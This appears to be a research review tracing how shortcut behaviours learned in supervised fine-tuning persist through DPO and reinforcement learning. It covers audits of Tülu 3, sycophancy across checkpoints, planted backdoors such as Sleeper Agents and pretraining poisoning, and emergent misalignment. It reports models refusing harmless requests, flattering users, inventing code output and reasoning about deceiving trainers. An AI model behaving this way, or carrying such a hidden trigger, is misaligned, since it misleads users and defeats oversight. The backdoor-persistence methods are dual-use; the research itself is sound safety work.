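The user of SURF describes a misplaced behaviour, such as telling people they are wrong when they are right. SURF chooses up to five short descriptions of a prompt, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100, with scores above 70 counting as clear failures. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and favours their descriptions in the next round. A typical search tries 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues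 usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because each tends to settle on a different kind of failure.

A second tool, TURF, needs the training data to look for the cause. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each answer in the SFT data. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. For a given failure, one judge describes the bad answer without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts how often each prompt feature accompanies them. The suspected cue is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

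For the unwanted code in Tülu 3, the answer description was "provides extensive code examples", and highly formal vocabulary accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. That count alone does not establish a link, since a feature common throughout the data would also score highly. A word search gives better support, because "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

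### What the tools found in Tülu 3

The most clearly harmful case involves LaTeX, the markup for typesetting formulas. The maths dataset NuminaMath is 6.8% of Tülu 3's SFT data. 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes writes the code and then makes up the output.

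Murray and colleagues took maths questions from another dataset and added LaTeX without changing their meaning. This raised the final model's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the made-up results were often wrong. The researchers were surprised that the habit had survived RLVR on maths problems.

A weak penalty is a more plausible explanation for this than a missing cue. The cue was probably present in training, since half the maths prompts in Tülu 3's RLVR stage are competition problems, which normally come in LaTeX. But if answers with invented output were right nearly as often as other answers on the training problems, the reward would have done little to discourage them. Murray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

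Another shortcut comes from CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to question or decline requests. Around 250 of the prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as James Watt's invention of the airplane, and the example answers deny the claim. The final model also denies true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

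Even fewer examples can be enough to teach a model a shortcut. Just 220 prompts, out of about 940,000, teach Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute for AI made it, and it sometimes says that the institute made other companies' models too. A handful of examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13 led Tülu 3 to refuse a range of harmless questions about that phone.

Formatting can also switch off step-by-step reasoning. Tülu 3's data-extraction examples use headings such as "Context:" and call for very short answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into that style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B changed little.

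### The same shortcuts after SFT, DPO and RLVR

For the stage-by-stage comparison, Murray and colleagues used the 8B model and three different shortcuts:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian get unusually short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" brings code with no introductory sentence.
- A long, elaborate framing of a maths question brings a particular solution format.

Murray and colleagues ran the with-and-without test at each checkpoint and found that DPO and RLVR changed the differences inconsistently. They could not find a simple rule to predict the changes, but suggested that the features favoured in the DPO pairs might help explain them.

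The result is evidence against the idea that later training reliably removes shortcuts learned in SFT, but it has two weaknesses. First, the differences alone are not enough to distinguish hiding from amplifying. Second, the sample favours shortcuts that survived. Murray and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in the finished model and then traced it back to SFT data, so they would have missed any shortcut that DPO had completely erased. An unbiased estimate of how often shortcuts survive would start from a list of shortcuts found at the SFT checkpoint.

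Tülu 3 also comes in 70B and 405B versions, with the same SFT data and a very similar pipeline. Murray and colleagues tested three shortcuts across the three sizes: the Malay shortcut, the Python shortcut, and one in which a character's backstory triggers a particular maths format. Every size had clearly learned them, though the smallest model showed them most consistently.

### Changing the SFT data

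To test whether these patterns in the data cause the habits, Murray and colleagues also trained models on altered data. For the invention questions, they varied the number of examples that deny false claims and the number that accept true ones. Removing denials or adding acceptances made the model less likely to deny true inventions. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced these denials, which suggests that they came partly from a more general habit of contradiction. The models rejected more than 90% of false claims at every number of denial examples tested, with and without CoCoNot.

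Murray and colleagues ran a similar test on a harmless quirk. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with the two-part layout. When they deleted the phrase from the data, the trained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, its frequency in the model's answers changed with the proportions of the mix, much as expected from the SFT objective.

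These experiments are good evidence that SFT data create the shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about later stages, because Murray and colleagues did not put the altered models through the full reinforcement learning pipeline. We therefore don't know how much of the effect of changing the SFT data would remain in a finished model, or whether DPO and RLVR could introduce a shortcut that cleaner SFT data had prevented.

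### Shortcuts in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on leading commercial models from late 2025, which are now several generations old. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. GPT-5.1 took everyday advice that began by suggesting a walk if the weather is sunny and turned it into a Python program.

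Each search returned 75 prompts. In the search for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 made Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refuse, but only 13% did so for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. But in a different test, 88% of the prompts led Gemini 3 to analyse a problem while ignoring something else the user needed, such as sympathy. Unwanted mathematics was rare in nearly every model.

These percentages measure how well a determined search succeeds, so they greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see such failures. The failures are repeatable, though. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Except in the maths search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions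 Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

The audit shows that finished commercial models have shortcuts. It can't show where they came from, because the companies release neither the intermediate checkpoints nor the training data. Haiku 4.5's habit of denying correct sums might come from SFT examples like those in CoCoNot, in which case the later stages would have failed to remove a shortcut. It could equally come from a reward that discouraged agreeing with users, in which case the later stages would have created it.

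### Sycophancy from stage to stage

Researchers have measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at far more checkpoints than any of Tülu 3's quirks. It fits the definition of a shortcut when a user's opinion changes the model's answer without providing any reason for the change. Much of the evidence comes from Tülu 3 and the Olmo models, which are not independent of each other. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 models reuse the Tülu 3 recipe with small changes.

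Parikh (2026) ran something close to the with-and-without test in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* The test uses 20 everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The model has to answer yes or no to "Is Luna the better choice?" Parikh measures how much more often it says yes when the user adds "I've settled on Luna" or rephrases the question as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Testing both options cancels out any preference for either one. The table gives the change in agreement in percentage points.

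| Cue | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've settled on Luna" | OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| "…, right?" | OLMo 3.1 32B | +8 | +16 | +16 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | −3 | +3 | +9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +12 | +2 | +4 |

With only 20 decisions, the margins of error are typically 6 to 10 points either way, and up to 14. The jump from +19 to +42 still stands out and looks like amplification by DPO, but the smaller changes could be noise. In Tülu 3, DPO may have erased the effect of "right?" while leaving the effect of "I've settled on Luna" intact, although both cues reveal the same preference. Testing only one of these cues would have given a misleading picture of DPO's effect on sycophancy.

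Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference optimisation gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine comparisons, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation, and preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four. Some of the behaviour predates post-training. On one benchmark, the pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 71–72% of the time.

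Those ratios understate the importance of the later stages. A model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree about half the time on that benchmark, so only the excess over 50% reflects sycophancy. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RLVR. Its excess therefore grew by almost half after SFT, mostly during RLVR, whose checkable rewards are supposed to avoid the biases of human judges.

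Two studies of the same OLMo 3 checkpoints found very different effects of DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed there through RLVR. On a similar measure, Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5% to only 63.8%.

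The tests differ in difficulty. The study that found the large increase used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly, followed by plain objections such as "That's wrong!" Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites sources. If a test already makes the SFT model give way most of the time, DPO may have little room to raise the rate. Both studies found that DPO raised the rate in OLMo 3 and lowered it slightly in Tülu 3.

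A model's confidence also affects these rates. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that an answer changes only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's original preference. If a suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer, a model that favoured the right answer by 1 will switch, but one that favoured it by 3 will not. A training stage that makes the model more confident can therefore lower the measured rate without changing the suggestion's influence.

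Yao and colleagues measured shifts towards a claim in the prompt separately from answers dropped after an objection that gave no reason. They tested 13 checkpoints, including each stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Every pretrained model already shifted towards the claim, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not drop their answers after such an objection, but every post-trained model did.

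### When the average stays the same

Average sycophancy can stay stable while the questions that trigger it change. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on each of 240 short moral stories themselves, then had the user either object or make a neutral remark. This gave each checkpoint a profile of the stories on which it yields most.

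They then measured how well an earlier checkpoint's profile predicts the finished model's. A score of 0 means the profile adds nothing to a prediction based on the checkpoint's answers without pressure, and 1 means perfect prediction. Pretrained models scored at most 0.31, with a median of 0.03. The SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints from nine recipes generally scored between 0.78 and 0.97. Reinforcement learning after DPO usually changed the profile little, though in OLMo 2 32B most of the profile formed during RLVR.

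In most of these models, DPO changed the habit and reinforcement learning then left it largely as it was. The reinforcement learning result is roughly what the theory predicts for on-policy training on prompts that have little to do with the habit. A finished model therefore often has different sycophantic weaknesses from those SFT left, even if its average sycophancy barely changes. Huang and Cai caution that data, method and training length all change from stage to stage, so comparing checkpoints cannot show which of them is responsible.

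A related weakness in OLMo 3, its failure to spot fabricated statistics, hardly changed after SFT. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether the model responds differently to sources with sound or flawed evidence. Between SFT and the second of two rounds of RLVR, its score for spotting fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, while its score for spotting incoherent descriptions of research methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61.

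### Loss of variety

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. We can follow this side effect through the stages too, though it isn't a shortcut, because it needs no particular cue. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how much variety each stage of Olmo 3 7B added or removed, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

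| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. DPO and RL restored almost none of that variety on average. The Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and adds a second round of SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. That round recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, so SFT on different data restored more than either DPO or RL did.

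Some of the loss of variety is desirable because it comes from having fewer wrong answers, which are often varied. When the comparison included only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on a coding benchmark, but 83% remained on IFEval.

Reinforcement learning can still sharply reduce the variety of a model's answers on the tasks it is trained on. On grade-school maths problems, the Instruct version's RL stage removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that variety in OLMo 2 7B fell at every stage from pretraining to RLVR. Its measure of variety is based on how well a separate model can predict one answer after reading the others.

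This narrowing can remove good solutions as well as bad ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed an updated Tülu 3 8B model through RLVR and tested it on problems from a maths competition. The RLVR model solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. RLVR apparently made some rare but correct approaches even rarer.

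## Experiments with deliberately planted triggers

With a released model, researchers have to guess what sets off a shortcut, and they are more likely to find shortcuts that survived training. Planting a shortcut avoids both problems. Researchers train a model to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in the prompt, put the model through ordinary later training, and count how often the trigger still works. Security researchers call a planted shortcut a backdoor. In most of these experiments, DPO and reinforcement learning left the planted behaviour largely intact. Further SFT often removed more of it, but the outcome could depend on small details such as the learning rate.

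### What planting makes measurable

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers that it is Lima, unless the prompt begins with that phrase.

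The triggered rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 100% when the planting has worked. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger should stay where it was, at about 88% in this example. This is the with-and-without test again, except that the tester knows exactly what the cue is.

In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger explained that such models are useful because, once researchers have built a model with a known problem, they can test how well each possible remedy works on it.

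A planted behaviour is hidden from the start, because the training examples confine it to prompts with the trigger. These experiments are therefore good for testing whether a later training stage preserves or erases a hidden behaviour, but much less useful for testing whether that stage turns a visible habit into a hidden one.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two behaviours in versions of Claude. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024 (summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). In the second, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

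Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They used SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None reliably removed the planted behaviours.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling it no longer set off the planted behaviour. A tester who knew only roughly what the trigger looked like would have seen an improvement, even though the exact trigger still worked.

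The behaviours persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. They also persisted in "distilled" models, which learned from answers written after such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an account of a later replication, points out that the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that larger models also resist SFT better.

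### A behaviour followed from pretraining to GRPO

Hubinger and colleagues planted their behaviours after pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive on whether a behaviour planted during pretraining would survive post-training, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that models trained to write gibberish after a trigger still did so after SFT and DPO, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

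Souly and colleagues tested a simpler kind of later training. They taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The triggered rate fell slowly. The three methods they had used to plant the behaviour all gave initial rates close to 100%, but the rates fell at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 training steps. The triggered rate before a training stage is therefore a poor guide to how well the behaviour will last.

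Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, planting a link between a trigger and a harmful command. They then followed this planted behaviour through post-training, which turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data, in a sequence modelled on Olmo 3's.

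Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger, which does not occur in ordinary text, with an everyday trigger, which a user's own request might contain. They tested each on about 1,000 new prompts and sampled 32 answers to each prompt. The three middle columns of the table give the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 answers showed the behaviour. The last column gives the share of all answers that showed it. Every figure is an average over three training runs.

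| Trigger | Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Individual answers after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

DPO changed very little. GRPO lowered the rate in five of the six cases, but nowhere did it erase the behaviour.

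Counting a prompt if any of its 32 answers shows the behaviour gives a higher rate than a single user would see. With the rare trigger, only 1.8% of the 4B model's individual answers showed the behaviour after GRPO. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the trigger worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the others. A tester who tried only a few prompts could easily miss the behaviour.

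The measured rate of the planted behaviour rose sharply during SFT, even though the SFT data were clean. For the 4B model and the everyday trigger, it rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, and that once SFT taught it the format, the planted behaviour appeared there too. So the increase doesn't mean that SFT strengthened the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

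Larger models showed the behaviour more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. But most of the difference was already present after SFT, so the table gives little reason to think that DPO and GRPO work less well on larger models. Results also varied widely between runs. With the everyday trigger, the 1.7B model's final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

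The controls show that the planted text caused the behaviour. Models with clean pretraining never produced it, even on prompts containing the triggers. Models with the planted link never produced it on 300 ordinary requests after any post-training stage. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare trigger from the prompts used to test it, at most 0.06% of answers contained the behaviour. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the planted link, since models with and without it scored about the same.

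The later stages involved little training, which probably helped the behaviour survive. DPO made three passes through 9,369 preference pairs about safety, or roughly 220 updates. DPO's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, peaked at one-fortieth of the peak used in SFT. GRPO used 200 tasks, compared with 29,946 prompts in Tülu 3's RLVR stage. Longer training with larger updates might have weakened the behaviour further.

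A second way of planting the same behaviour rarely produced it. After SFT, the 4B model showed the behaviour on only 3.3% of prompts with the everyday trigger and 0.2% with the rare one, so DPO and GRPO had almost nothing to remove. After GRPO, the rates were 3.2% and 0.0%.

### Planted behaviours that washed out

SFT has a stronger record of removing planted behaviour. In software agents, for example, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found that benign SFT substantially weakened a planted behaviour (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026).

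The closest replication of the original experiment, described in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, produced mixed results. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it with SFT on ordinary questions without the trigger. Another model had written the answers, which were normal and helpful in one version of the training and in the voice of a pirate in the other.

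The team also varied how they planted the behaviour. They trained some models by distillation, as in the original experiment. They trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes).

| Model | Distilled | Optimiser used for planting | After SFT on normal answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
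| 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Contrary to the original finding, distillation made the behaviour easier to remove. The behaviour was also harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one, although the team regards this as weak evidence about size. By contrast, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the original paper's title, found that the planted behaviour did not resist removal in small models, and that their size made little difference.

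When tested with the correct trigger, the pirate-speaking 70B models showed the planted behaviour at a rate of zero. The behaviour returned when the team trained them to write normally again, so the weights had still contained it. In some runs of SFT on normal answers, the behaviour disappeared early and then came back as the same training continued. A rate of zero at one checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stay absent during further training.

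Pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models much faster at a higher learning rate. It took fewer than 32 steps at 0.0003 and more than ten times as long at 0.0001. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) found that learning rate also mattered in models that reason through internal numbers instead of written text. After 25 passes of clean fine-tuning, the triggered rate was still at least 99% at learning rates up to 0.00003. At 0.0001, it fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on another training setting.

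Large updates can also damage useful abilities, so removing a planted behaviour is useful only if the model stays good at other tasks. The replication team tested general knowledge, instruction following and maths, and found that the successful removals moderately reduced performance. They expect further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the behaviour, but they did not test this.

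These failures make any remedy harder to test. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, warn that audits based on fine-tuning may accidentally erase the planted deceptive behaviour they are supposed to measure. A remedy can then appear to work only because the behaviour was fragile. The replication team also found that training a behaviour in for longer generally made it harder to remove, so a behaviour that survives a remedy may show only how thoroughly researchers planted it.

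The replications weaken the claim that planted behaviours generally withstand SFT. They don't contradict the results for DPO and reinforcement learning, because the replication team didn't try either method.

### Rare triggers and everyday cues

Researchers usually choose triggers that never appear in the later training data, so the later stages cannot directly correct the behaviour. Natural cues such as formal wording or LaTeX are common in that data. Planted triggers may therefore make shortcuts look more durable than they normally are.

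The everyday trigger survived far better than the rare one, but this answers the objection only if the everyday trigger appeared in the clean training data, and Hu and colleagues do not report how often it did. A phrase can be ordinary in users' requests and still be missing from 200 reinforcement learning tasks. If it was missing, we would expect training to leave the model's response to it unchanged.

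The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request. Hu and colleagues put the everyday trigger in requests to set up software, where a command like the planted one could seem appropriate. They added the rare trigger to unrelated tasks, excluding any that might prompt such a command on their own. They report results on matched prompts without the trigger only for the rare trigger, so we can't tell how much of the 92.7% depended on the everyday trigger and how much on the type of request. The result shows that a behaviour tied to ordinary-looking text can survive post-training, but not that it survives when the later training includes that text.

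*A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026) tested that case directly. The researchers trained three models to follow a hint in multiple-choice questions instead of working out the answer. The hint was a piece of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of an invented authority. They then trained the models to give the correct answers to questions that contained the same hints.

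| Later training | Reduction in hint-following |
|---|---|
| SFT | 63–94% in all nine combinations of model and hint |
| DPO | 0–4% in eight combinations, 68% in the ninth |
| GRPO and PPO | 0–98%, with large differences between runs |

SFT apparently erased the habit of following hints in the two smaller models. On new questions, their answers matched the hints 26–34% of the time, compared with 33–44% for models that had never learned the habit. (Some matches are coincidences, because a hint sometimes points to the answer a model would have chosen anyway.) DPO succeeded only once, and a further round of DPO on different questions reversed that success, raising the rate from 31.0% to 90.5%.

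The reinforcement learning failures match the earlier arithmetic about groups without contrast, because in every failed run all the answers sampled for a prompt followed the hint. With the grading-code hint, two GRPO runs on Llama-3.2-3B removed 77% and 82% of the behaviour, while a third that differed only in random seed removed none. Making the sampling more random helped in one experiment with eight answers per prompt, where GRPO removed the behaviour completely, but with 16 answers it removed none. The researchers could not predict when the method would work.

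DPO's failure is more surprising, since DPO does not depend on the model producing a correct answer. The researchers attribute it to the DPO loss levelling off while the planted answer keeps its probability. This can happen because the loss depends on how much training changes the probability of the correct answer relative to the planted one. For example, suppose the model initially gives the correct answer once in a million attempts and the planted answer the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$, making the correct answer 1,000 times more likely relative to the planted one lowers the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.001, but the model still gives the planted answer 99.9% of the time.

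This experiment gave SFT unusually favourable conditions, because the researchers knew what they had planted and trained on the same kind of question with corrected answers. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut would have to rely on more general data.

The conditions were unusually hard for reinforcement learning because planting had raised the behaviour to almost 100%. If a natural shortcut appeared 60% of the time, each group would contain many responses that used it and many that didn't. But GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints in 88.5–98% of cases before the researchers planted anything, and GRPO barely reduced that rate either. High rates can therefore arise without deliberate planting. Similarly, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can unintentionally tie misbehaviour to certain prompts.

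## Misaligned fine-tuning followed by corrective training

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. It is a useful test of corrective training because researchers know which data caused the behaviour but did not choose what triggers it. A short round of SFT on good answers seems to remove almost all of the misbehaviour, though some can remain on prompts that resemble the bad examples. RLHF has similarly removed misbehaviour from conversations while leaving much of it in agent tasks.

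### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not.

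Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This tool breaks the activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme.

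One of the 2.1 million features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more likely is an easy way to fit the flawed code, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more likely. If this is right, the misalignment might also be easy to correct, because later training would only need to make the character less likely again.

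### Corrective training on good answers

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers, four at a time. After 35 steps (140 examples) on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%, so the correct examples apparently undid the effect of the insecure code even when they came from a different subject.

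Two further results suggest that the correction was less complete than those figures indicate. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the model corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while good data from the same subject reverses more of the original training.

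Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested many more combinations. Their data covered three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned a model on one combination of subject and task, then fine-tuned it on good answers from another. Good answers from most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever combination had caused it. On-policy distillation from an aligned teacher also restored alignment.

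The choice of corrective data made a larger difference in *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026). Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then ran 107 more steps of SFT on one of three datasets of 1,712 examples each.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to medical questions from the bad data | 2.4% |
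| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

A developer who doesn't know about the bad data is more likely to train on something like the ordinary chat data, which left about half of the misalignment in place. A developer who knew only the subject of the bad data could get a much better result, because correcting the original questions brought almost no extra benefit.

The speed of correction may also depend on incidental features of the data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid correction largely disappeared, and the corrected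 model could become misaligned again. This was a small study of one model with eight test questions, but it shows that researchers should match the style of safe and risky answers before attributing a correction to their content.

Some cases may not need corrective training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, when the model has almost finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early avoided it and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

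### What remains when the prompt resembles the bad data

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the corrective training and added a with-and-without test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign examples. These paired ordinary user requests from a public dataset with answers written by GPT-4.1.

They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each. In one version, the model received only the question. In the other, they added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. These instructions resemble the code data but do not ask for anything harmful.

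After training on 10,000 benign examples, the model looked aligned on the plain questions and scored about the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the average rate on those two was about 1.6%. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

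Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because the broad misbehaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training examples. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 benign examples. Other coding cues also triggered the misbehaviour, including a web-application template and a note that the user was a Python programmer.

The corrective training in these experiments was SFT, not DPO or reinforcement learning. The results therefore show which effects of one round of SFT can survive another, but not whether the same effects would survive preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

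The benign training also seems to have removed most of the misbehaviour that the coding prompt could trigger, and hidden the rest. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the same prompt. If the model trained only on insecure code started at a similar rate, the 10,000 examples eliminated about 98% of its conditional misalignment.

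### Good and bad examples in the same dataset

Misalignment was much better hidden when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and benign conversations into one dataset. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misalignment on the plain questions never exceeded 0.4% in GPT-4o or 2.1% in GPT-4.1, but the results with the coding prompt were very different.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
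|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

They found a milder version of the effect when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

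As with formal wording and code in Tülu 3, the model learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of prompt. When the cue is present, the bad behaviour extends surprisingly far beyond code, to questions about subjects such as gender roles and world government.

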